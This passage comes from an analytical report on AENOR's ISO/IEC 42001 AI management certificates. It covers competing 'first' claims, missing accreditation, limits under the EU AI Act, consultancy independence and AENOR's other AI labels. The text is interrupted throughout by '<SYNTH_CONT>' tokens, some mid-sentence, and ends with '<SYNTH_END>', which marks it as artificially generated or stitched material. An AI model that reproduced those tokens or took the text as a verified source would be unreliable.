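These claims can all be true because each refers to a different category. The two Iberdrola companies were first among AENOR's clients, not necessarily among all certified organizations. Their announcement includes this limit in its opening sentence, but David Martínez Fernández, the director of Iberdrola Clientes, later omits it: "We're the first company to certify its AI Management System." The announcement contains no evidence for that wider claim.

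Izertis was not AENOR's first client, so it claims to be the first only among technology consultancies. By December 2025, Iberdrola could not claim to be the first multinational with a certificate, because Izertis already had one and had offices in several countries. Iberdrola's claim about GURIA therefore depends on the words "global process".

Moeve's claim needs the most qualification. Iberdrola Energía España, also an energy company, had its AI management certified a year earlier, so only the "entire lifecycle" and the "industrial setting" are left to distinguish Moeve. Covering the lifecycle is not very distinctive, because Annex A has a group of controls on the life cycle of AI systems, and a company that builds and runs its own models would normally apply most of them. Whether models that support electricity production also count as industrial depends on the definition.

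For a buyer, being certified first is mainly evidence of a company's early interest. It can also be a slight disadvantage, because AENOR certified the two Iberdrola companies and Izertis before ISO/IEC 42006 set specific rules for AI auditors. Under AENOR's general rules, their first surveillance audits should have happened by about May 2026. The results of those audits would be more useful to a customer than the order of certification.

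### Similar announcements that do not belong on the list

Indra and the public body Red.es hold different AENOR certificates for AI, as Bolsamania's *Indra obtiene la certificación de Aenor* (2026) and AENOR's *Certificado de Conformidad Compromiso con la IA Responsable* show.

The headline of Qué!'s *Adiós al caos de la inteligencia artificial en las empresas* (2026), published on 17 November, announced a pioneering certificate for an unnamed "large consultancy". This was probably the communications consultancy Tinkle. The article's summary concerns who checks texts, analyses and digital strategies created by machines, which fits Tinkle's business, and PR Noticias' *Tinkle se convierte en la primera consultora en España* (2026) reported Tinkle's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate six days later. AJA Registrars Europe, not AENOR, certified Tinkle.

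PR Noticias's headline called Tinkle the first consultancy in Spain with the certificate, but the article limits the claim to communications agencies. Without that limit, the claim would be wrong, because Izertis had its certificate 18 months earlier. The article also gives the standard as "UNE-EN ISO/IEC 42001:2023", which combines the name of the 2026 Spanish edition with the year of the international one.

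### Latin America

As of early December 2026, no organization in Latin America is publicly known to hold an AENOR certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, although AENOR has operations in Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico, Peru, the Dominican Republic and Central America. This finding is less certain for Chile, Colombia and Central America than for the other countries, because a small local announcement there could more easily have gone unnoticed.

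SEIDOR (2026), a technology consultancy, announced in February that its certified AI management system covers Spain, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Peru. It did not name the certifier, so there is no basis for counting it as an AENOR client. Peru's national quality institute, Inacal, has approved a Peruvian edition of the standard, NTP-ISO/IEC 42001:2025, according to its *Primera norma técnica para sistemas de inteligencia artificial en el Perú* (2025).

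The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) reported in September 2025 that organizations in Colombia could now adopt the standard and certify their systems against it. Adoption by a national standards body makes a standard easier to use in local contracts and tenders, but organizations can be certified without it. AENOR certified the Iberdrola companies before Spain had its own edition of the standard, and it could have done the same for a client in Bogotá or Mexico City.

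AENOR does certify information security in the region. In the Dominican Republic, it granted ISO 27001 certificates to the Ministry of Energy and Mines and to the body that coordinates the national electricity grid, according to Central Noticias. The country had only five such certificates in ISO's 2022 survey. Organizations with an audited security system are natural candidates for an AI management system, so their small number may be one reason AI certification has been slow to appear there.

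AENOR's Spanish clients operate internationally, but their certificates do not necessarily cover their Latin American operations. Izertis has offices in the Americas, but its certificate lists none of them. Iberdrola did not name the countries whose mailboxes GURIA handles, and Konecta did not publish a list of certified sites. A Latin American customer of any of these groups can ask for the certificate and check whether it lists the local company's name and address.

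## How far the certificate supports a claim of trustworthy AI

AENOR promises more in its marketing than in its certificates. AENOR writes on its service page that ISO/IEC 42001 certification "guarantees the safe and responsible use of AI", and lists customer trust, regulatory compliance and alignment with the EU AI Act among the benefits. An audit of a management system cannot guarantee safe AI, but it can provide evidence that an organization manages its AI with some care. That evidence is stronger if the auditor is competent and independent.

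### What AENOR promises and what its auditors check

AENOR (2025) wrote in its press release on Izertis that the certificate attested the "correct" use, development and deployment of the company's AI. The Iberdrola announcement three months earlier, published in Atalayar as *Iberdrola España, a pioneer in certifying its Artificial Intelligence Management System*, contains almost the same phrase. On the Izertis certificate itself, AENOR certifies only that the company has an AI management system that conforms to ISO/IEC 42001:2023, within a stated scope. A customer can hold AENOR to the certificate's wording, but probably not to the press release.

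The table sets AENOR's main promises beside the evidence its auditors can gather.

| AENOR's promise | What an audit can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and responsible use | The organization assesses risks and effects by a defined method and acts on the results | Whether a system is safe enough for a particular use |
| Minimised risks | It applies controls to the risks it has identified | Whether it missed a risk or accepted too much |
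| Compliance with regulations | It has considered the relevant legal requirements | Whether each AI system complies |
| Transparency | It has decided what to tell users and others, and keeps records | Whether customers can see those records |
| Correct use of AI | Staff followed the procedures in the cases the auditors sampled | How often the system or its users make mistakes |

AENOR has a good case when it writes that certification lets organizations "demonstrate their commitment" to safe and responsible use. The audit supports that wording much better than it supports "guarantees", which appears elsewhere on the same page. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, so AENOR's clients chose to let outsiders interview their staff, read their records and come back every year. A company that only publishes a list of AI principles takes no such risk. An international committee wrote the requirements, so neither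 AENOR nor its clients could lower them. The certificate also helps buyers, few of whom could afford to audit every supplier themselves.

### Whether anyone has checked AENOR's AI audits

AENOR's audit reports are confidential, so outsiders usually have to rely on accreditation to judge its AI audits. According to ENAC, accreditation provides evidence that a certifier acts impartially, has staff who understand both auditing and the client's sector, spends enough time on each audit and makes sound decisions.

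On 18 March 2026, AENOR listed no accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. The list, AENOR's *Acreditaciones y reconocimientos para las actividades de certificación, verificación, inspección y ensayo* (2026), is 23 pages long and includes activities as specific as certifying Serrano ham and Canary Islands bananas, so AENOR is unlikely to have forgotten AI. The foreign accreditations it lists do not cover the standard either. The US accreditor ANAB covers AENOR's certification of quality and environmental management systems, and the accreditors listed for Chile, Mexico, El Salvador, Ecuador and the Dominican Republic cover other subjects. The list also omits ISO/IEC 27701, the privacy standard.

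Seven of AENOR's eight publicly known AI clients had announced or received their certificates by that date. AENOR does not appear to have announced an accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 since then, but it may have obtained one. A buyer can check ENAC's online register to see whether AENOR is now accredited.

ENAC's annual report for 2025, the *Memoria*, is weaker evidence. It lists 136 accreditations for certifying management systems, held by 35 certifiers, and its breakdown by standard has no row for ISO/IEC 42001. However, the rows add up to only 129, and they omit ISO/IEC 27701, for which ENAC accredited Bureau Veritas in November 2025. An accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 could therefore be among the missing seven. ENAC's director general, Beatriz Rivera, writes in the report that qualified assessors in emerging technologies are scarce and expensive, which may be one reason accreditation for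 AI has been slow.

AENOR has ENAC accreditation for information security, but the current schedule, ENAC's *Anexo Técnico / Technical Annex Nº 01/C-SG028* (2025), covers only certification to ISO/IEC 27001. After a combined audit, a client could therefore hold an accredited security certificate and an unaccredited AI certificate, and ENAC's mark on the security certificate would not apply to the AI one.

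Lack of accreditation does not invalidate a certificate, and the audit behind it may have been thorough. AENOR already works under ENAC's supervision in many other fields, and it can use much of the same procedure for AI. But without accreditation, there is no outside check on the AI-specific part, such as whether AENOR's auditors understand machine learning well enough to question a client's test results. ENAC notes that public tenders increasingly favour accredited certification, so a company that wants the certificate for a bid would benefit from reading the tender conditions before choosing a certifier.

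Organizations in Spain had an accredited alternative by mid-2026. On 4 June, the law firm ECIJA (2026) announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from SGS, a Swiss certification company accredited by ANAB. SGS's *ECIJA Abogados Becomes First Law Firm in Spain to Attain ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) confirms the accreditation. ECIJA claimed to be the first law firm in Spain to obtain the certificate under international accreditation, but SGS's headline omits that condition.

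ANAB's accreditation of SGS gives ECIJA's clients a reason to trust SGS's auditors. Organizations certified by AENOR could not offer their own clients a comparable reason in March 2026. The SGS audit still does not test ECIJA's AI tools. SGS is no more cautious in its marketing than AENOR, as it writes that certification demonstrates a commitment to fairness "while ensuring that AI is developed and deployed safely and ethically".

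### What the certificate means under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes its heaviest obligations on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. If a developer follows a harmonised standard, one cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it complies with the Act on the points the standard covers unless they have contrary evidence.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not create a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. UNE's April 2026 edition reflects the standard's adoption at European level, which is not the same as citation in the Official Journal.

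Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organization sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The EU AI Act, however, aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and its obligations apply whatever the organization's objectives are. A recruitment software company could therefore accept a risk by its own criteria, document the decision properly and keep its certificate while breaking the Act.

On 19 October 2026, the European Commission announced that the Official Journal had cited EN 18286:2026, a standard for quality management of high-risk AI systems, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Developers of high-risk systems who follow this standard are now presumed to meet the EU AI Act's quality management requirements. Before the citation, developers had no harmonised standard to follow and might reasonably have offered an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate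 as the closest substitute. A buyer of a high-risk system now has good reason to ask about EN 18286 before ISO/IEC 42001.

A company with an AIMS should be able to reuse many of its records for EN 18286, including risk assessments, test results and supplier checks. It still has to check them against each requirement of the new standard. Quality management is only one part of the Act, which also has requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight.

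AENOR's use of the word "alignment" is fair if it means that an AI management system helps a company prepare for the EU AI Act. Its promise of "ensuring compliance with regulations" is unjustified, because no management system audit checks every AI system against every applicable law.

Under the Act's original timetable, the obligations for high-risk uses such as recruitment were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. ECIJA's statement in June 2026 that the Act was "now in full effect" was therefore premature under either timetable. Developers should check their deadlines in the current consolidated text of the Act rather than rely on a certifier's brochure.

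### Consultancy and certification under one brand

AENOR Confía certifies organizations' AI management, and its sister company AENOR Conocimiento sells advice on it. AENOR's service *Organization committed to the responsible use of AI* helps organizations formalize commitments, prepare for regulation and manage the changes AI brings to a workforce. AENOR describes the service as a first step towards alignment with standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor might hesitate to find fault with a system that colleagues in the same group had helped to design.

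ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids a certification body, or any company it controls, from providing management system consultancy. AENOR Confía does not control AENOR Conocimiento, since both belong to the same holding company, so the prohibition does not apply. The standard still treats consultancy from a related company as a significant threat to impartiality. The remedy it recognizes is for the certifier to wait at least two years after the consultancy ends before certifying that management system.

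AENOR applies that rule. It states that AENOR Confía will not certify a management system within two years of AENOR Conocimiento advising on it. It also tells clients that using the consultancy will not make certification easier, faster or cheaper. These are proper safeguards, but they are the minimum that ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires. They also depend on accurate records, which is one reason applicants must declare any consultancy they have received.

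Two areas are less clear. The first is AENOR's "Commitment to responsible AI" label, whose specification has almost the same title as the consultancy service. The two-year rule covers management systems, and also products if their certification requires an assessment of the client's management system. AENOR does not explain whether the label counts as either. If the rule does not cover the label, a client could buy the advice and then the label within a few months.

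AENOR's *Fundamentals for responsible Artificial Intelligence* advertises standard training courses as well as courses designed for a particular company's teams and needs. ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not count training as consultancy if the trainer gives only general information. A trainer who used a tailored course to work out a client's risk criteria would be providing consultancy. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but a client that has taken a tailored course should keep the materials in case anyone asks what it covered.

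### Evidence that certification improves AI

AENOR lists greater efficiency and better decision-making among the benefits of certification, but its service page contains no figures or studies to support them. Good evidence would compare errors, complaints or incidents at certified organizations and at similar uncertified ones, before and after certification. A simple comparison between the two groups would be misleading, because well-managed companies are more likely to apply. Izertis, for instance, already had six other certifications. The same problem affects studies of information security certificates.

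The certificates' short history also limits how far they support a claim of trustworthy AI. By December 2026, AENOR's first AI clients had held their certificates for less than two years, so none of its AI clients had completed a three-year certification cycle.

A clean audit does not replace this evidence. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that in 2026, for the second year in a row, an independent audit of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, found no nonconformities. The audit covered governance, risk assessment, data management, transparency, human oversight and supplier management. That is a good result for Microsoft's management of Copilot, but it does not show how often the assistant summarises a contract wrongly.

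A certified company can supply better evidence itself. Suppose the furniture retailer in the earlier example had checked its chatbot's answers about refunds before building the AIMS and found that 4% were wrong. If the rate fell to 1% a year later, customers would learn more from those two figures than from the certificate. The improvement might have come from a newer language model, though, so the retailer would need to record when it changed the model and when it changed its procedures.

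### AENOR's two other AI labels

The table compares the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with AENOR's two other AI labels, neither of which can replace it.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Commitment to responsible AI | Responsible AI with Microsoft tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the requirements | ISO and IEC | AENOR | AENOR, with Microsoft |
| Subject | An AI management system | A set of commitments | AI built with Microsoft tools |
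| Early holder | Iberdrola Clientes, February 2025 | Red.es, December 2025 | Indra, July 2026 |

The commitment label's specification, EP 40201:2025, makes some commitments mandatory, and AENOR lets each client choose others to suit its strategy and risks. Red.es, a public body attached to Spain's digital ministry, was the first organization to obtain the label. Its commitments include adopting an AI policy, protecting data and people, keeping AI under human oversight and minimising greenhouse gas emissions, according to AENOR (2026). Certified organizations must keep their commitments public, so citizens can hold them to specific commitments.

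AENOR's three-year certificate for Red.es, issued on 23 December 2025, covers commitments on acquiring, developing and using "any" AI system within Red.es's remit. This is a wider scope than most of the ISO/IEC 42001 certificates have, but a wide scope is easier to achieve for a set of commitments. AENOR wrote the requirements, sells the label and carries out the assessment, so a buyer should ask to read the specification before giving the label much weight.

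The Microsoft-based label comes closer to assessing actual AI systems. Indra Group (2026), a Spanish defence and technology company, obtained it on 13 July for two AI agents built with Microsoft Copilot Studio. One helps new employees settle in, and the other checks compliance with Indra's IT service management system. The assessment covered Indra's method for developing and running agents, including requirements, data quality, configuration, a pilot and maintenance. Indra wrote that the label confirms that the agents' behaviour meets verifiable criteria, but its announcement includes neither the criteria nor any test results.

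The label's independence is harder to judge. AENOR developed the specification with Microsoft, whose technology the agents use, and Indra wrote that people from all three organizations worked as a cohesive team from the start. Close cooperation may produce a practical specification, but "team" is an odd word for an assessor and the company it is assessing. AENOR also works with Microsoft to promote innovation with generative AI, so it has an interest in the technology's success.

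AENOR's catalogue describes the label as a certificate for how an organization develops and governs AI with Microsoft tools. Indra's announcement names only two certified systems, so customers can't assume that the label covers Indra's other agents.

### Questions for a certificate holder

A buyer can learn most of what the certificate leaves out by asking the certified supplier. If the supplier's AIMS is working, it should already have the answers on file.

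- **Which standard or specification did the auditor use?** "AENOR-certified AI" could refer to any of the three certificates.
- **Does the scope include the system we are buying and the company that will run it?** The supplier should provide the certificate and the statement of applicability it refers to.
- **Who accredited the certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, and under what number?** Some certificates print this information. For example, the quality certificate that ACCM (2025) issued to the publisher of Spain's official gazette gives ACCM's ENAC accreditation number. An accreditation for information security is not an answer.
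- **Who helped you prepare, and when did that work end?** If it was AENOR Conocimiento, at least two years should have passed before AENOR Confía certified the system.
- **What did the last audit find, and what did you change as a result?** The supplier may refuse to share the full report, but it can describe one nonconformity and how it corrected it.
- **Is this a high-risk system under the AI Act?** If so, the buyer should ask whether the developer follows EN 18286 and how it meets the Act's other requirements.
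- **How often does the system make mistakes on work like ours?** The answer should include the date of the test, the number of cases, the pass mark and whether the supplier has changed the model since.
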